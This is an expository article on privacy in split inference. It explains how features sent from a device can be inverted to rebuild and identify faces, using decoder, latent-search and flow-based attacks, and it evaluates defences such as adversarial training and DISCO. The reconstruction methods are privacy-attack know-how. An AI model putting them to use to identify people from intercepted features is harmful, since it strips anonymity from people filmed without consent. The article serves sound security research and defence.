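# Hiding identity in split inference: client-side encoders and feature-inversion attacks

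## How split inference works and who might read the features

Split inference runs one neural network on two machines. A phone, camera or other device runs the first few layers and sends their output, called the intermediate features, to a server, which runs the remaining layers and returns an answer. The layers on the device form the client encoder, written Enc, and the layers on the server form the downstream model, written f. The photograph or video itself stays on the device.

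The features a device sends in split inference keep much of the information in the original image, and someone who obtains them can often rebuild a recognisable likeness of the person in it. Researchers call this a feature-inversion attack. Engineers have nonetheless often treated split inference as a privacy measure, because the server holds no image. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed client encoders and ways of altering features before they leave the device, which are meant to hide the person's identity while still letting the server perform its task. Others have then tried to break these defences, often successfully.

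### Why a device would send features

Split inference in its present form comes from work on phone assistants. In *Neurosurgeon*, Kang, Hauswald and colleagues (2017) timed AlexNet, then a standard image classifier, on a single 152-kilobyte picture. Uploading the picture took 95 milliseconds over Wi-Fi, 180 over LTE and more than 870 over 3G. A graphics processor in the data centre then needed 6 milliseconds to classify it, while the mobile device's own graphics processor took 81. On a slow connection, uploading took far longer than the calculation. Their program, also called Neurosurgeon, predicts how long each layer will take on either machine and splits the network at the best point. Compared with sending everything to the cloud, answers arrived 3.1 times faster on average across eight applications, and the device used 59.5% less energy.

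Cutting the network later saves bandwidth but leaves more work to the device. In AlexNet, the first convolutional layers output a large amount of data, and only the pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small neighbourhood, shrink it again, by up to 4.7 times.

Newer vision networks make the bandwidth problem worse. Eimon, Merlos and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Coding for Scalable Machine Vision*, describe object detectors whose first part outputs 1,024 feature maps at four resolutions, which can take more bandwidth than the original video. The Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG) is therefore writing a standard for compressing features, called Feature Coding for Machines, which would let a camera from one manufacturer work with a server from another. MPEG issued a committee draft earlier in 2026. SIGMM Records' *MPEG Column* reports that the text advanced to Draft International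 Standard at the group's Hangzhou meeting, which MPEG (2026) had scheduled for 17 to 23 October. Eimon and colleagues' intended uses include shop and street cameras, connected cars and augmented-reality glasses, all of which film people who have not asked to be filmed.

In tests on detection, segmentation and tracking, Eimon and colleagues' split system needed on average 85.14% fewer bits for the same task accuracy than a system that compresses the video and runs the whole network on the server. The savings in computation are less certain. On average, the feature compressor took 4.39 times as long to run as the layers the device handed over to the server, so if the only goal is to save computation, the device would often do better to run those layers itself. The compressor ran faster than those layers only in object tracking.

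Eimon and colleagues call the privacy of split inference strong because the device transmits features instead of video. They measured bits, accuracy and running time, but did not try to reconstruct the video. Less than a year later, four of the same researchers, at Florida Atlantic University, published a method for reconstructing images from the features. In that paper, *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) observe that the image "is often taken to be protected" because it never leaves the device, and they present their results as a challenge to that view. Whether reconstruction is an attack depends on who does it. They point out that it can also be a service, since a guard who gets an alert from a detector may well want to see the picture.

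### One face photo, from phone to answer

*Crafter* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that alters the features on the device before sending them, and tests it on data including face photos of 128 by 128 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each photo is 49,152 numbers.

Alice's phone passes her photo, X, through the client encoder, which may have as few as two convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter matches the patch at each position. This produces a stack of grids, one per filter. For 128-pixel photos, Wang and colleagues used stacks of three sizes, from 64 grids of 16 by 16 (16,384 numbers) to 64 grids of 32 by 32 (65,536 numbers, more than the photo itself contains). The grids also keep the photo's layout, so the values in the top left corner describe the top left of the photo. This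 is a good part of why someone can work backwards from them to the photo.

The phone sends this stack, Enc(X), to the server, where the downstream model applies the remaining layers to compute the answer, f(Enc(X)). In tests on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the answer consisted of forty yes-or-no judgements about the face, such as whether it has bangs or a big nose. Splitting the network does not itself reduce accuracy, so any loss comes from the defence. Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* that the two halves give exactly the same output as the undivided network as long as nobody retrains or modifies either of them.

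The server now holds both an answer and Alice's features. Someone with access to the features rebuilds an image from them, submits it to an external database of faces, and gets back a name.

### The deployment scenario and the development scenario

Wang and colleagues distinguish two situations in which a user would send features. One is deployment, and their example is a makeup recommender that reads facial attributes such as dark hair and black eyes from a customer's photo but should not record who the customer is. The company trains Enc and f end to end before the service opens. It then gives Enc to every customer and keeps f on its own servers, because the full model is too large for a phone. Neither part changes after that, and customers send features and receive predictions.

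In the development scenario, the server has no finished model yet. Suppose a company wants to build a facial expression detector and asks volunteers to contribute data from photos of their faces. No volunteer has enough photos or computing power to train such a model alone. The company releases Enc as a general feature extractor, the volunteers run their photos through it and send back the features, and the company trains f on them. The company may not have settled on the task when it releases Enc.

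Public photos could replace the volunteers, but the model would perform worse. To estimate how much worse, Wang and colleagues picked one of CelebA's forty attributes at random and removed from the public photos every face labelled as lacking it, to imitate a lopsided public collection. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model trained on those photos alone scored 0.76, compared with 0.82 when the users' data was added.

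A defender's options differ between the two scenarios. A company that has f can train identity out of the encoder and check at every step whether the recommendations still work, but a company that releases an encoder before the task is chosen has to decide what to keep without knowing what the server will need. In the deployment scenario, the encoder is also hard to replace once customers have it, because f has adapted to its output. Wang and colleagues warn that a simple replacement may no longer suit the task. Alice herself cannot retrain f, but she can alter the features that Enc produces before her phone sends them, as Crafter does.

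In both scenarios, the company that trains the encoder is also the party from which Alice needs protection, and if it wanted faces, it could ship an encoder that preserves them. Defences that rely on how the company trains the encoder therefore assume what cryptographers call an honest-but-curious server, whose operator follows the agreed procedure, including the promised training, but tries to learn more than the task requires from the data it receives.

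### The attackers

An insider at the server receives Alice's features during normal operation, while an interceptor, or man in the middle, captures them in transit. Cryptographic protocols that let the server compute on features it cannot read would prevent both from reading the features without reducing the task's accuracy, but Higgins and colleagues note that these protocols add significant computation and communication.

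Attackers also differ in what they know about the encoder. A black-box attacker cannot see its weights but can run it on as many images as they like and see the features it outputs. They can use these pairs of images and features to train a second network that maps features back to images. A white-box attacker also has the weights, so they can calculate how changing a candidate image would change its features, and adjust the image to bring its features closer to those Alice sent.

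Attackers on split inference normally have white-box access, because the company gives the encoder to every user. In many other areas of computer security, this would be a pessimistic assumption. An insider already has a copy of the encoder, and an interceptor can sign up as a customer, install the app and extract the weights from their own phone. Wang and colleagues therefore design their defence against a white-box attacker and expect it to hold against weaker ones.

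Black-box attacks are still worth studying. Perera and colleagues choose that setting because it assumes little, so it also covers encoders whose makers disclose nothing about the internals, and because an inversion network, once trained, needs no optimisation for each new picture.

Both kinds of attacker can download as many photos of strangers' faces as they want. Wang and colleagues assume that neither has a photo of Alice, reasoning that if an attacker already had several, the harm would be done and hiding one more would be pointless. I would not accept this so quickly, because the lookup at the end of the attack works only if somebody already holds a photo with her name on it. A woman whose portrait is on her employer's website may still not want a stranger to know that she uses a particular service. The harm in that case is the link between a face that is already public and something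 she did in private.

Attackers may also know how the defence works. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker has redesigned or retrained with that knowledge. In a simple version, the attacker runs their own photos through the defended system, collects the protected features, and retrains the reconstruction network on the pairs of photos and features. Any customer can do this. The defender also has to choose a defence first and can't change features the phone has already sent, so an attacker can store them and try again later with a better method.

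Wang and colleagues say that a defence offers "false security" if it holds only against attackers who do not take it into account. They argue that a defence should be judged by the best result that any attack achieves against it, whether basic or adaptive and at any level of access. This demanding standard is the right one here because a real attacker will pick the attack that works.

### Three harms and the scores for them

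"Privacy" covers several different things in this literature, and a defence against one of them may do nothing for another.

Recovering pixels means the attacker obtains an image close to the original, including the background, clothes and anything else in the frame.

In attribute inference, the attacker learns a property, such as age or gender, with or without reconstructing the image. In an example from Higgins and colleagues, a server that offers to detect dogs receives a photo of a dog and a cat, and nothing prevents its operator from also looking for cats. The attacker trains a classifier on features with known labels. These features can come from people other than the target because, for example, beards look similar on different faces.

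To recognise an unknown person, the attacker must learn that the face is Alice's. A classifier trained on strangers' photos cannot do this, because it can name only the people in its training data. The attacker therefore reconstructs a likeness from the features, and a person or a face-recognition system can then match it to her. Wang and colleagues treat this recognition as the harm to prevent. They consider it harder to stop than the leak of a single attribute, because identity depends on the general appearance of a face and has no separate part that an encoder could drop.

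The makeup recommender's server is supposed to learn the user's attributes, so no defence can hide all of them, and attributes narrow down identity. Forty yes-or-no answers allow about a trillion combinations. The real number of distinguishable faces is far smaller, because many attributes are correlated and classifiers make mistakes, but a defence is still unlikely to remove all identity information from features that support forty correct answers.

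It is hard to measure whether a reconstruction reveals Alice's identity, because both obvious tests can fail. The first compares the reconstruction with her photo by SSIM, a score of pixel-level structural similarity. But two genuine photos of Alice in different light and from different angles have a low SSIM, even though anyone who knows her would recognise her in both. The second uses a face-recognition system to name the person in the reconstruction. But small changes to a photo of Alice can mislead the system into returning the wrong name, while a friend would still recognise her. Fawkes and LowKey, two tools for people who post photos online, make such changes on purpose.

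So a low SSIM is no proof that the identity is hidden, and neither is a failed recognition. Wang and colleagues look for both at once, and they also asked human participants to match reconstructions to photos. Their main scores, which also serve to compare other defences, are these:

| Score | What it measures | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification accuracy | Share of reconstructed faces that a recognition model assigns to the right person | Lower means better privacy |
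| SSIM | Pixel-level structural similarity between reconstruction and original | 1 means identical; lower means better privacy |
| Feature similarity | Cosine similarity between the identity embeddings of reconstruction and original | 1 means the same direction; lower means better privacy |
| Mean AUC | Average quality of the server's attribute classifiers | 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect; higher means a more useful service |

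A face-recognition model turns a photo into a vector, called an identity embedding, that lies close to the vectors of other photos of the same person. Comparing embeddings gives a graded result, whereas identification accuracy is based only on hits and misses.

Identification accuracy, which Wang and colleagues call "Eval Acc", depends heavily on the recogniser used. For CelebA, they trained a recognition model on four fifths of each person's photos and tested it on reconstructions of the remaining fifth. The model was thus trained on photos of people the attacker has never seen, so it represents an acquaintance of Alice's or a well-stocked database rather than the attacker's own tools. For two other face datasets, they used FaceNet and Microsoft's Azure Face service. Percentages are hard to compare between experiments that use different recognisers and lists of candidates, but comparisons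 within one experiment are safer.

The AUC for one attribute is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen face that has the attribute than to a randomly chosen face that lacks it. Mean AUC is the average over all the attributes. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1, so a fall of 0.05 is a tenth of the range between them.

Most defences have a setting that trades privacy against usefulness, and researchers report results at several values of it. An identification accuracy near zero is hard to interpret without the mean AUC, because a phone could also achieve it by sending random numbers, which would be useless.

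## How a face is reconstructed from features

An attacker who holds Alice's features, Enc(X), looks for an image that the client encoder would turn into the same numbers. Usually many images fit, because the layers on the phone discard some detail. Two photos that differ only in skin texture can produce almost the same features, and so can an image that looks like static. To choose among these images, the attacker needs to know what faces look like, and can learn this from public photos.

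### Decoder, latent search and hybrid

Researchers call the network that a black-box attacker trains to map features back to images a decoder, Dec. Training minimises the average, over public photos X′ of strangers, of

‖Dec(Enc(X′)) − X′‖²

where the double bars stand for the distance between two images over all their pixel values. The attacker then feeds Alice's features to the decoder and gets a picture, Dec(Enc(X)), in a single pass. Wang and colleagues trained their decoder for 500 rounds through the public photos.

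Training a decoder on squared error tends to produce blurry pictures. Perera and colleagues explain that such a decoder returns roughly the average of all the images that share the same features. The average is sharp where those images agree, perhaps on the position of the eyes, and blurred where they differ. In a face, the blurred parts can include the details that distinguish one person from another.

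A white-box attacker can search for the image instead, but Wang and colleagues warn that a search over raw pixels easily ends at an image that means nothing to a viewer. The usual remedy is a face generator, G. The attacker trains it as one half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other tries to tell them from real photos. The finished generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector z, into a realistic face of nobody in particular. The attacker looks for

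z* = the z that minimises ‖Enc(X) − Enc(G(z))‖²

and takes G(z*) as the reconstruction. They draw a random z, generate a face, run it through their own copy of the encoder and measure how far its features lie from Alice's. With the encoder's weights, they can calculate which small change to z would narrow the gap. They make that change and repeat. Wang and colleagues took 600 such steps. Their latent vectors had 500 numbers for CelebA and 3,000 for LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild), a collection of web photos of public figures.

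The hybrid attack combines the two. The attacker starts from the decoder's output, X̂ = Dec(Enc(X)), and adjusts its pixels directly to minimise ‖Enc(X) − Enc(X̂)‖². This needs no generator, because the starting image already resembles the right face. Wang and colleagues used 150 optimisation steps on LFW.

They ran these attacks on features without any protection and measured identification accuracy:

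| Attack | Access to the encoder | CelebA | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Black-box | about 34% | 92.97% |
| Latent search | White-box | 49.22% | 81.77% |
| Hybrid | White-box | no figure | 97.65% |

The two datasets had different recognisers and image sizes (64 pixels square for CelebA, 128 for LFW), so only comparisons within a column are very informative. On LFW, every attack exposed at least 80% of the faces.

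On LFW the latent search also did worse than the decoder, although it uses the weights and the decoder does not. A white-box attacker is never worse off than a black-box one, since they can ignore the weights, but a particular white-box method can still do worse than a black-box method. The latent search starts at a random z, and the gap between the two sets of features doesn't shrink steadily from there to the right face, so the search can get stuck at a wrong face whose features match better than those of any similar face. Wang and colleagues attribute the LFW result to the random start. The hybrid's result supports this explanation, since the hybrid uses the weights from a good starting point and beats both other methods.

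They also trained a small network to guess a suitable z from the features. On LFW, 100 steps starting from its guess gave reconstructions as good as 600 steps had given before. A defence tested only against a search from a random start may therefore score well partly because the search happened to start from a poor z.

### Stronger image generators

The generators in these experiments were small networks that the researchers trained themselves. Much better ones are free to download, and attackers' results have improved since 2023 largely because of them.

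*GAN You See Me?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the small generator with StyleGAN, a face generator that converts z into a second vector, w, and uses copies of w to control the style of each layer. Its attack, GLASS, searches over z for a rough match and then adjusts the copies of w separately. With the network cut at a middle layer, GLASS reduced the perceptual distance between reconstruction and original to 0.140, from 0.298 for an earlier search. This distance, LPIPS, is computed from the internal features of a trained network. It is meant to agree with human judgement and is 0 for identical images. A variant, GLASS++, trains a network to predict the copies of w from the features and starts the search there.

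*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to the outputs of the generator's blocks. StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, builds an image in stages, with early blocks setting the overall appearance and later blocks the local detail. The paper's method, progressive feature optimisation, starts with the ordinary search over z and w. It then adjusts the first block's output directly, together with w, until the encoder's features match the target's as closely as possible, passes the result to the next block, and repeats the process there. This search adjusts far more numbers and can reach faces that no single z would produce. It could also drift towards images that are no longer faces, so the method keeps each block's output within a fixed distance of its starting value.

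On CelebA faces of 64 by 64 pixels, with an early cut, the reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.945. The SSIM was 0.867 without the block-by-block stage, and 0.918 with that stage but without the distance limit. The method took 20,000 optimisation steps in these experiments, and Qiu and colleagues name the amount of computation as its main weakness. It also works best with the encoder's weights. Quality fell considerably when they replaced the gradients with a search that only queries the encoder.

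### FIA-Flow: one step, few examples

*What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) presents FIA-Flow, a two-stage attack that needs neither the weights nor a search for each image. Like a decoder, it learns from pairs of images and features, but a few thousand pairs are enough.

In the first stage, an alignment module translates the features into the internal language of an existing image generator. Modern generators do not usually work on pixels. A separate network, an autoencoder, compresses each image x into a smaller grid of numbers, its latent code z_x, and can decompress the code into an image again. The alignment module takes the stolen features and produces a grid of the same shape, z_s. It first rearranges values from the many feature channels into a finer spatial grid. A network that works at several resolutions then processes this grid, and a side branch combines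 what the different resolutions contain. Training minimises

‖z_s − z_x‖² + |D(z_s) − x|

where D is the autoencoder's decompressor and the second term is the average absolute difference in pixels. In other words, the module should produce the code that the autoencoder would have given the original photo, and the code should decompress into something close to that photo.

This stage alone gives blurred pictures. Its codes have the right shape and roughly the right content, but they fall outside the range of codes the decompressor was trained on.

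The second stage corrects this with flow matching, a way of training a network to move points from one distribution to another. Generators that use it normally start from random noise. Ren and colleagues start from z_s and draw a straight line from there to the true code:

z_t = (1 − t)·z_s + t·z_x, for t from 0 to 1

A network v learns to predict the velocity along the line from z_s to z_x, which is constant at z_x − z_s. Since z_s is already close to z_x, the attacker can cover the distance in one step, z_s + v(z_s, 0), and decompress the result. Extra loss terms measure the difference between the reconstructed image and the original, in pixels and in LPIPS.

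The network v is Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator. Its own weights stay frozen while training adjusts a small set of added weights for the new task. The attack needs little data partly because the frozen weights already capture what pictures look like in general. Ren and colleagues trained it on 4,096 pairs, under 0.32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of photos of objects and animals.

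They attacked five networks: the classifiers AlexNet, ResNet-50 and Swin-B, the object detector YOLO11n, and DINOv2-B, a general-purpose vision model. They scored the 1,000 test reconstructions by how often a separate classifier still identified the object in the original photo. The rate was 71.3% for ResNet-50 split at an early layer and 70.6% for Swin-B, compared with 65.2% and 68.5% for the best competing attacks, which had the weights and optimised every image separately. Rates were lower where the features came from deeper layers: 42.8% for DINOv2-B, 28.8% for AlexNet and 23.6% for YOLO11n, compared with 17.7%, 16.1% and 14.6% for the best competing attacks.

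The second stage, the flow step, makes the most difference where the features hold the least detail. For the last block of ResNet-50, the classifier recognised 4.4% of the reconstructions from the alignment module alone and 36.8% after the flow step. The flow step did not reduce the pixel error. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as pixel error falls, was 20.36 dB before the step and 20.31 dB after it.

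With only 128 pairs, FIA-Flow still reached 27.7% at this layer, slightly ahead of the best competitor's 27.3%. Any customer could query the encoder 128 times in an afternoon. The attack also worked without retraining on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. By the more lenient of two criteria, an object detector's outputs on the reconstructions and the originals agreed at a rate of 69.0%, compared with 50.4% for the best competitor.

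These tests used photos of objects and scenes, and Ren and colleagues did not measure whether a person in a reconstruction could be identified. The attack could clearly be trained on faces, but its scores can't be compared with the identification accuracies on CelebA and LFW.

### Reconstruction for people and for other models

Perera and colleagues (November 2026) address a limitation of FIA-Flow. Many images fit the same features, but FIA-Flow starts from one predicted code and always returns the same picture for a given set of features. Its flow network also never receives the features, only the code that the alignment module made from them.

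Perera and colleagues first train a network to predict the average code, μ, of all the images that fit the features f. A second network predicts how those codes spread around the average, including how neighbouring values vary together. An unclear edge, for example, affects several neighbouring positions at once. The attacker draws a starting point

z_0 = μ(f) + A(f)·ε

where ε is random noise and the matrix A(f) gives the noise the predicted spread. A flow network, again built on Stable Diffusion 2.1, carries this point to a finished code in 20 steps, and at each one it receives the features as well, matched position by position to the picture. A new draw of ε gives a different picture for the same features.

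They tested the method on five networks, including the classifier ConvNeXt and the general-purpose model DINOv3, using 68,410 training images of 512 by 512 pixels. They also retrained FIA-Flow on the same data, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion more fully than Ren and colleagues had because this improved the results. For ConvNeXt, the new method had the better LPIPS, 0.171 against FIA-Flow's 0.201 with its usual single step and 0.186 with five. FIA-Flow had the better PSNR, 21.86 against 20.78. The two measures often disagree in this way because PSNR is based on pixel error, which usually favours a blurred average over a sharp picture with one detail slightly out of place. Training the new method took 56 hours of computing on an Nvidia A100 processor, which a private individual could afford to rent, compared with 103 hours for FIA-Flow.

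Perera and colleagues also gave the reconstructed pictures to vision models unrelated to the attacked network. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave 80.6% of the ConvNeXt reconstructions the same label as the originals. A model that outlines objects scored 65.9% on the reconstructions when they treated its outlines of the originals as correct, compared with 62.7% on those from retrained FIA-Flow, which uses a single step. They present this as a useful service, since a server could take on new tasks without any change to the device. It also means that a company that collects Alice's features for one purpose could later run other image-analysis software on her reconstructed photo.

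Compressing the features before sending them, as a device might do to save bandwidth, gave only partial protection, removing much of the detail but leaving a good part of the content. Perera and colleagues compressed ConvNeXt's features with JPEG at a very low quality setting, which lowered the network's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The attack's LPIPS rose to 0.353 and its object-outlining score fell to 37.7%.

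Every method built on a strong generator fills in whatever details the features do not determine. This makes little difference for a landscape, but in a face the generator can produce a plausible nose that is not Alice's, and the image will look as convincing as a correct one. An attacker cannot tell from the image's sharpness whether it shows Alice or a stranger with a similar face.

### How much a deeper split helps

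A device that runs more layers before sending anything generally gives away less. Li and colleagues explain that the width and height of the features shrink with depth, as the network gradually turns information about where things are into information about what they are. Qiu and colleagues measured the effect on 64-pixel CelebA faces by cutting ResNet-18, a common image classifier, at three successively deeper points. The table gives the SSIM of the reconstructions, so lower numbers mean better privacy:

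| Attack | Earliest cut | Middle cut | Deepest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over pixels, no generator | 0.731 | 0.603 | 0.310 |
| Decoder | 0.764 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| GLASS | 0.885 | 0.801 | 0.636 |
| Progressive feature optimisation | 0.945 | 0.857 | 0.697 |

Deeper cuts hurt the search over pixels most, which relies almost entirely on the features, and the decoder least, which matched GLASS at the deepest cut. When the features contain less information, the attacker depends more on prior knowledge of faces. Qiu and colleagues checked this by training the generator on FFHQ, a different collection of face photos. This lowered their own method's SSIM by 0.023 at the earliest cut and by 0.160 at the deepest.

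Ren and colleagues moved the cut through ResNet-50, which has sixteen main blocks, and got these results with FIA-Flow on ImageNet photos:

| Blocks on the device | PSNR | Classifier names the right object |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.01 | 71.3% |
| 6 | 29.65 | 71.0% |
| 10 | 26.29 | 69.8% |
| 16 | 20.31 | 36.8% |

Running ten blocks on the device instead of three lowered the attacker's success rate by 1.5 percentage points. The rate dropped sharply only at the sixteenth block, which leaves the server almost nothing to compute, and even then the classifier recognised more than a third of the pictures. A company that splits a network to reduce the phone's workload would lose that benefit long before it gained much protection.

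Better attacks also undo the protection once gained by running more blocks on the device. FIA-Flow reaches 69.8% with ten blocks on the device, while the best competing attack reaches 65.2% with only three. Attackers can store features and invert them later, so an engineer choosing a depth today has to allow for future attacks.

Wang and colleagues measured identification accuracy at shallow cuts. In the ResNet-18 version of their system, the phone runs the first convolution and two of eight blocks. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues ran a face recogniser on reconstructions from different depths, so their results don't show how quickly identity is lost as the cut moves deeper. Identity could be lost faster than general image content, because fine facial detail disappears first as the feature grid shrinks, or more slowly if the network's task depends on faces.

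### Who decides whether a reconstruction gives someone away

Ren and colleagues argue that the usual image-quality scores miss what a person would learn from a reconstruction. They add two scores based on descriptions of the original photo and the reconstruction by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI vision-language model. The first is the share of pairs in which the model, comparing the two descriptions, judges that the main object is the same. The second is the similarity of the two descriptions according to BERTScore, which compares the meanings of their words.

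The text-similarity score poorly distinguishes good reconstructions from useless ones. For AlexNet, one old attack produced pictures in which the classifier recognised no objects and the chatbot matched 1.2%, yet their descriptions scored 0.860. FIA-Flow, with 28.8% recognised, scored 0.900. Across all five networks the score ranged only from 0.855 to 0.929, so a score of 0.86 does not mean that 86% of the private content leaked.

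For the last block of ResNet-50, taking ten flow steps instead of one raised the same-object score from 18.0% to 38.3%, while the classifier's result barely changed, from 36.8% to 36.9%, and PSNR fell. Ren and colleagues interpret the higher score as a sign that more private information leaks. The score may also have risen because extra steps produce cleaner pictures, which are easier for a chatbot to describe. It would hardly work for portraits, since "a woman with dark hair" describes Alice and many other people.

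Face recognisers, the obvious alternative for judging identity, can also fail. When Wang and colleagues altered LFW photos with a tool called LowKey before encoding them, the recogniser failed on most of the reconstructions, although their SSIM was as high as without LowKey.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, measured how much the choice of recogniser affects the scoring of reconstructed faces. They studied a different attack, the inversion of trained classifiers, in which the attacker has a finished face-recognition model but no features from anyone's photo, and reconstructs a typical face of a person from the training data. Researchers usually score these reconstructions with one standard recogniser, Inception-v3. Smith and colleagues also scored the same saved images with a version of Inception-v3 that they had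 trained on deliberately misleading images. Such training pushes a model to rely more on structure that people can see, such as the shape of the eyes and mouth, and less on faint patterns that they cannot.

On FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photos, the standard recogniser identified 82.3% of the faces reconstructed from an undefended model and 43.0% of those from a model that was itself given this kind of training, so the second model looked about twice as private. The other recogniser identified 46.3% and 90.1% of the same images, respectively, which made the undefended model look more private. Smith and colleagues treat neither recogniser as definitive and recommend scoring reconstructions with more than one.

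They did not test transmitted features, but the same error could arise in split inference. Wang and colleagues partly guarded against it by also scoring their LFW reconstructions with Microsoft's Azure Face service as well as FaceNet, and the defences compared similarly under both. However, two commercial-style recognisers may make the same errors, and a recogniser trained to rely on visible structure would have been a harder test.

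## Training the encoder against a simulated attacker: adversarial learning and DISCO

A company that knows its server's task in advance can train the client encoder to resist inversion before giving it to customers. In this method, called adversarial learning, the company builds a decoder to simulate an attacker and adjusts the encoder until the decoder fails while the server's model still succeeds. The original tests looked encouraging, but much of the protection disappeared when attackers kept training their decoders after the encoder's release.

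### The game

Xiao, Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving and Task-Oriented Representations*, applied the method to the forty facial attributes of CelebA. Three networks take part: the client encoder Enc, the downstream model f and the simulated attacker's decoder Dec. Like a black-box attacker's decoder, Dec tries to minimise the reconstruction error,

L_rec = the average of ‖Dec(Enc(X)) − X‖²

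while the encoder and the downstream model together minimise

L_task − λ·L_rec

where L_task is the error in f's answers. Because of the minus sign, the encoder gains whenever the reconstructions get worse. The weight λ sets how much task error the company will accept in exchange. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and at a very high λ the encoder produces features that are useless to everyone, including the server.

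The method treats the whole picture as secret, so the company doesn't need names or identity labels. Earlier adversarial methods hid one specified attribute, such as gender, and needed photos labelled with it.

Xiao and colleagues set aside 160,000 CelebA photos as the company's private training data and another 40,000 as photos that an attacker could have collected. One round of training then goes as follows:

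1. The company holds Enc and f fixed and runs a batch of the attacker's photos through Enc.
2. Dec turns the features into pictures. The company compares them with the photos and adjusts Dec to reduce the difference.
3. The company now holds Dec fixed, runs a batch of its private photos through Enc and passes the features to both f and Dec.
4. It calculates both errors and adjusts Enc and f so that the task error falls and the reconstruction error rises. The calculation runs backwards through Dec, which reveals the feature values that Dec relied on, and Enc changes most in those places.

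In the next round, Dec is trained on the slightly changed encoder, and training alternates between the two until the scores level off. The company then puts Enc in its app and f on its servers, and no longer needs Dec.

### What the first tests found

Xiao and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the encoder and, in their main tests, took the features from its last layer, so the phone did almost all the computation and the server ran only two small layers. They measured the server's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which suits yes-or-no labels when one answer is much more common than the other. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. Adversarial training lowered the coefficient from 0.641 to 0.612.

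They compared the reconstructions with the originals using the face-recognition model OpenFace. The defence lowered the cosine similarity from 0.551 to 0.515, and from 0.585 to 0.513 against a stronger decoder trained with a second network that judged whether its images looked real. They also tried an attack that trains a network to predict the identity embedding directly from the features, without reconstructing the image. The defence helped more here, lowering the similarity between predicted and true embeddings from 0.835 to 0.574.

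They then added a second penalty term to the encoder's training, based on a perceptual distance of the same kind as LPIPS, and raised its weight step by step:

| Weight of the perceptual term | Server's task score | Similarity of reconstructed face | Similarity of predicted embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.862 |
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.710 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.604 |
| 5 | 0.255 | 0.502 | 0.530 |
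| 10 | 0.000 | 0.294 | 0.374 |

In the last row, the server's predictions are guesses and the reconstructions look close to an average face, so an attacker gets a similarity of about 0.3 from features that contain almost no information. The drop from 0.551 to 0.515 in the main test was about a seventh of the way to that level, and going much further made the service useless.

Giving the server a smaller task worked better. When Xiao and colleagues trained an encoder only to detect smiling, without a simulated attacker, the reconstructed faces had a similarity to the originals of 0.460, compared with 0.585 for the forty-attribute encoder. Adding the simulated attacker lowered the similarity to 0.424. The reconstructions looked like average faces, either smiling or not smiling.

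The results for different depths are harder to believe. At the first of six cuts, where features normally reveal nearly everything, adversarial training lowered the similarity from 0.98 to 0.36 without any loss in the task score. At the last cut, it lowered the similarity only from 0.54 to 0.51. A single early layer can hardly have erased a face while keeping all forty attributes. It more probably rearranged the features in a way the decoder had not learned to invert.

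Xiao and colleagues also calculated how far apart different people's features lie, relative to the spread among photos of one person. A lower ratio makes people harder to tell apart. Adversarial training lowered the ratio at the first five cuts, and the paper reports that it also fell at the last cut, which the main tests used, from 2.58 to 1.49. But the paper inverted the ratio for that cut. Calculated like the others, from the variances in the same table, the ratio rose from 0.39 to 0.67, so by this measure adversarial training made people easier to tell apart there.

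### DISCO: dropping channels for each image

In *DISCO*, Singh, Chopra and colleagues (2020) found that in the features produced by earlier adversarial methods, many channels, the separate grids in the stack, showed much the same face. Deleting some of these channels does little to hide the face if others still show it. The paper also found that a single channel often preserved the layout of the whole image.

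Their system therefore first divides a photo of 112 by 112 pixels into 64 tiles, enlarges each tile to full size and passes it through a convolutional layer, so that each of 64 input channels describes one tile. If the phone later drops a channel, it is more likely to remove a part of the face that no other channel contains.

The encoder turns these 64 channels into features, and a small filter network gives each feature channel a score. The phone converts each score to one or zero, multiplies the channel by it, and sends the result. The pruning ratio, R, determines how many channels become zero. Because the filter computes its scores from the features themselves, two photos can lose different channels.

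The company first trains Enc and f on the task alone. It then trains the filter against a simulated attacker, as described above, while f adapts to the missing channels. Only the filter learns to hinder the attacker. Singh and colleagues chose this separation so that the filter would specialise in finding the channels that leak and a company could keep several filters for different secrets. A phone can also change R without a new encoder, as long as the company has trained f with several values of R.

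Singh and colleagues tested reconstruction with a white-box attack that starts from an untrained image-generating network and adjusts it until the encoder's output matches the intercepted features:

| Defence | SSIM | PSNR | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 31.58 | 97.35% |
| Earlier adversarial method | 0.68 | 20.49 | 97.15% |
| DISCO | 0.38 | 11.61 | 95.66% |

DISCO more than halved the structural similarity, while accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. Singh and colleagues also tried to hide one attribute while the server predicted another. With gender as the secret and smiling as the task, an attacker's accuracy on CelebA fell from 72.9% to 61.2%, while the server's fell only from 91.6% to 91.0%. DISCO did less well when the two attributes were related. It reduced an attacker's accuracy at predicting whether the person's mouth was open only from 81.4% to 78.3%, because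 it is hard to recognise a smile without information about the mouth.

The reconstruction scores in the table overstate how well DISCO resists reconstruction. Singh and colleagues report that a trained decoder worked much better against DISCO than the attack they used for the table, but less well than that attack against every other method. They judged by eye that the decoder's faces were realistic but no longer showed the right person, and did not check this with a face recogniser.

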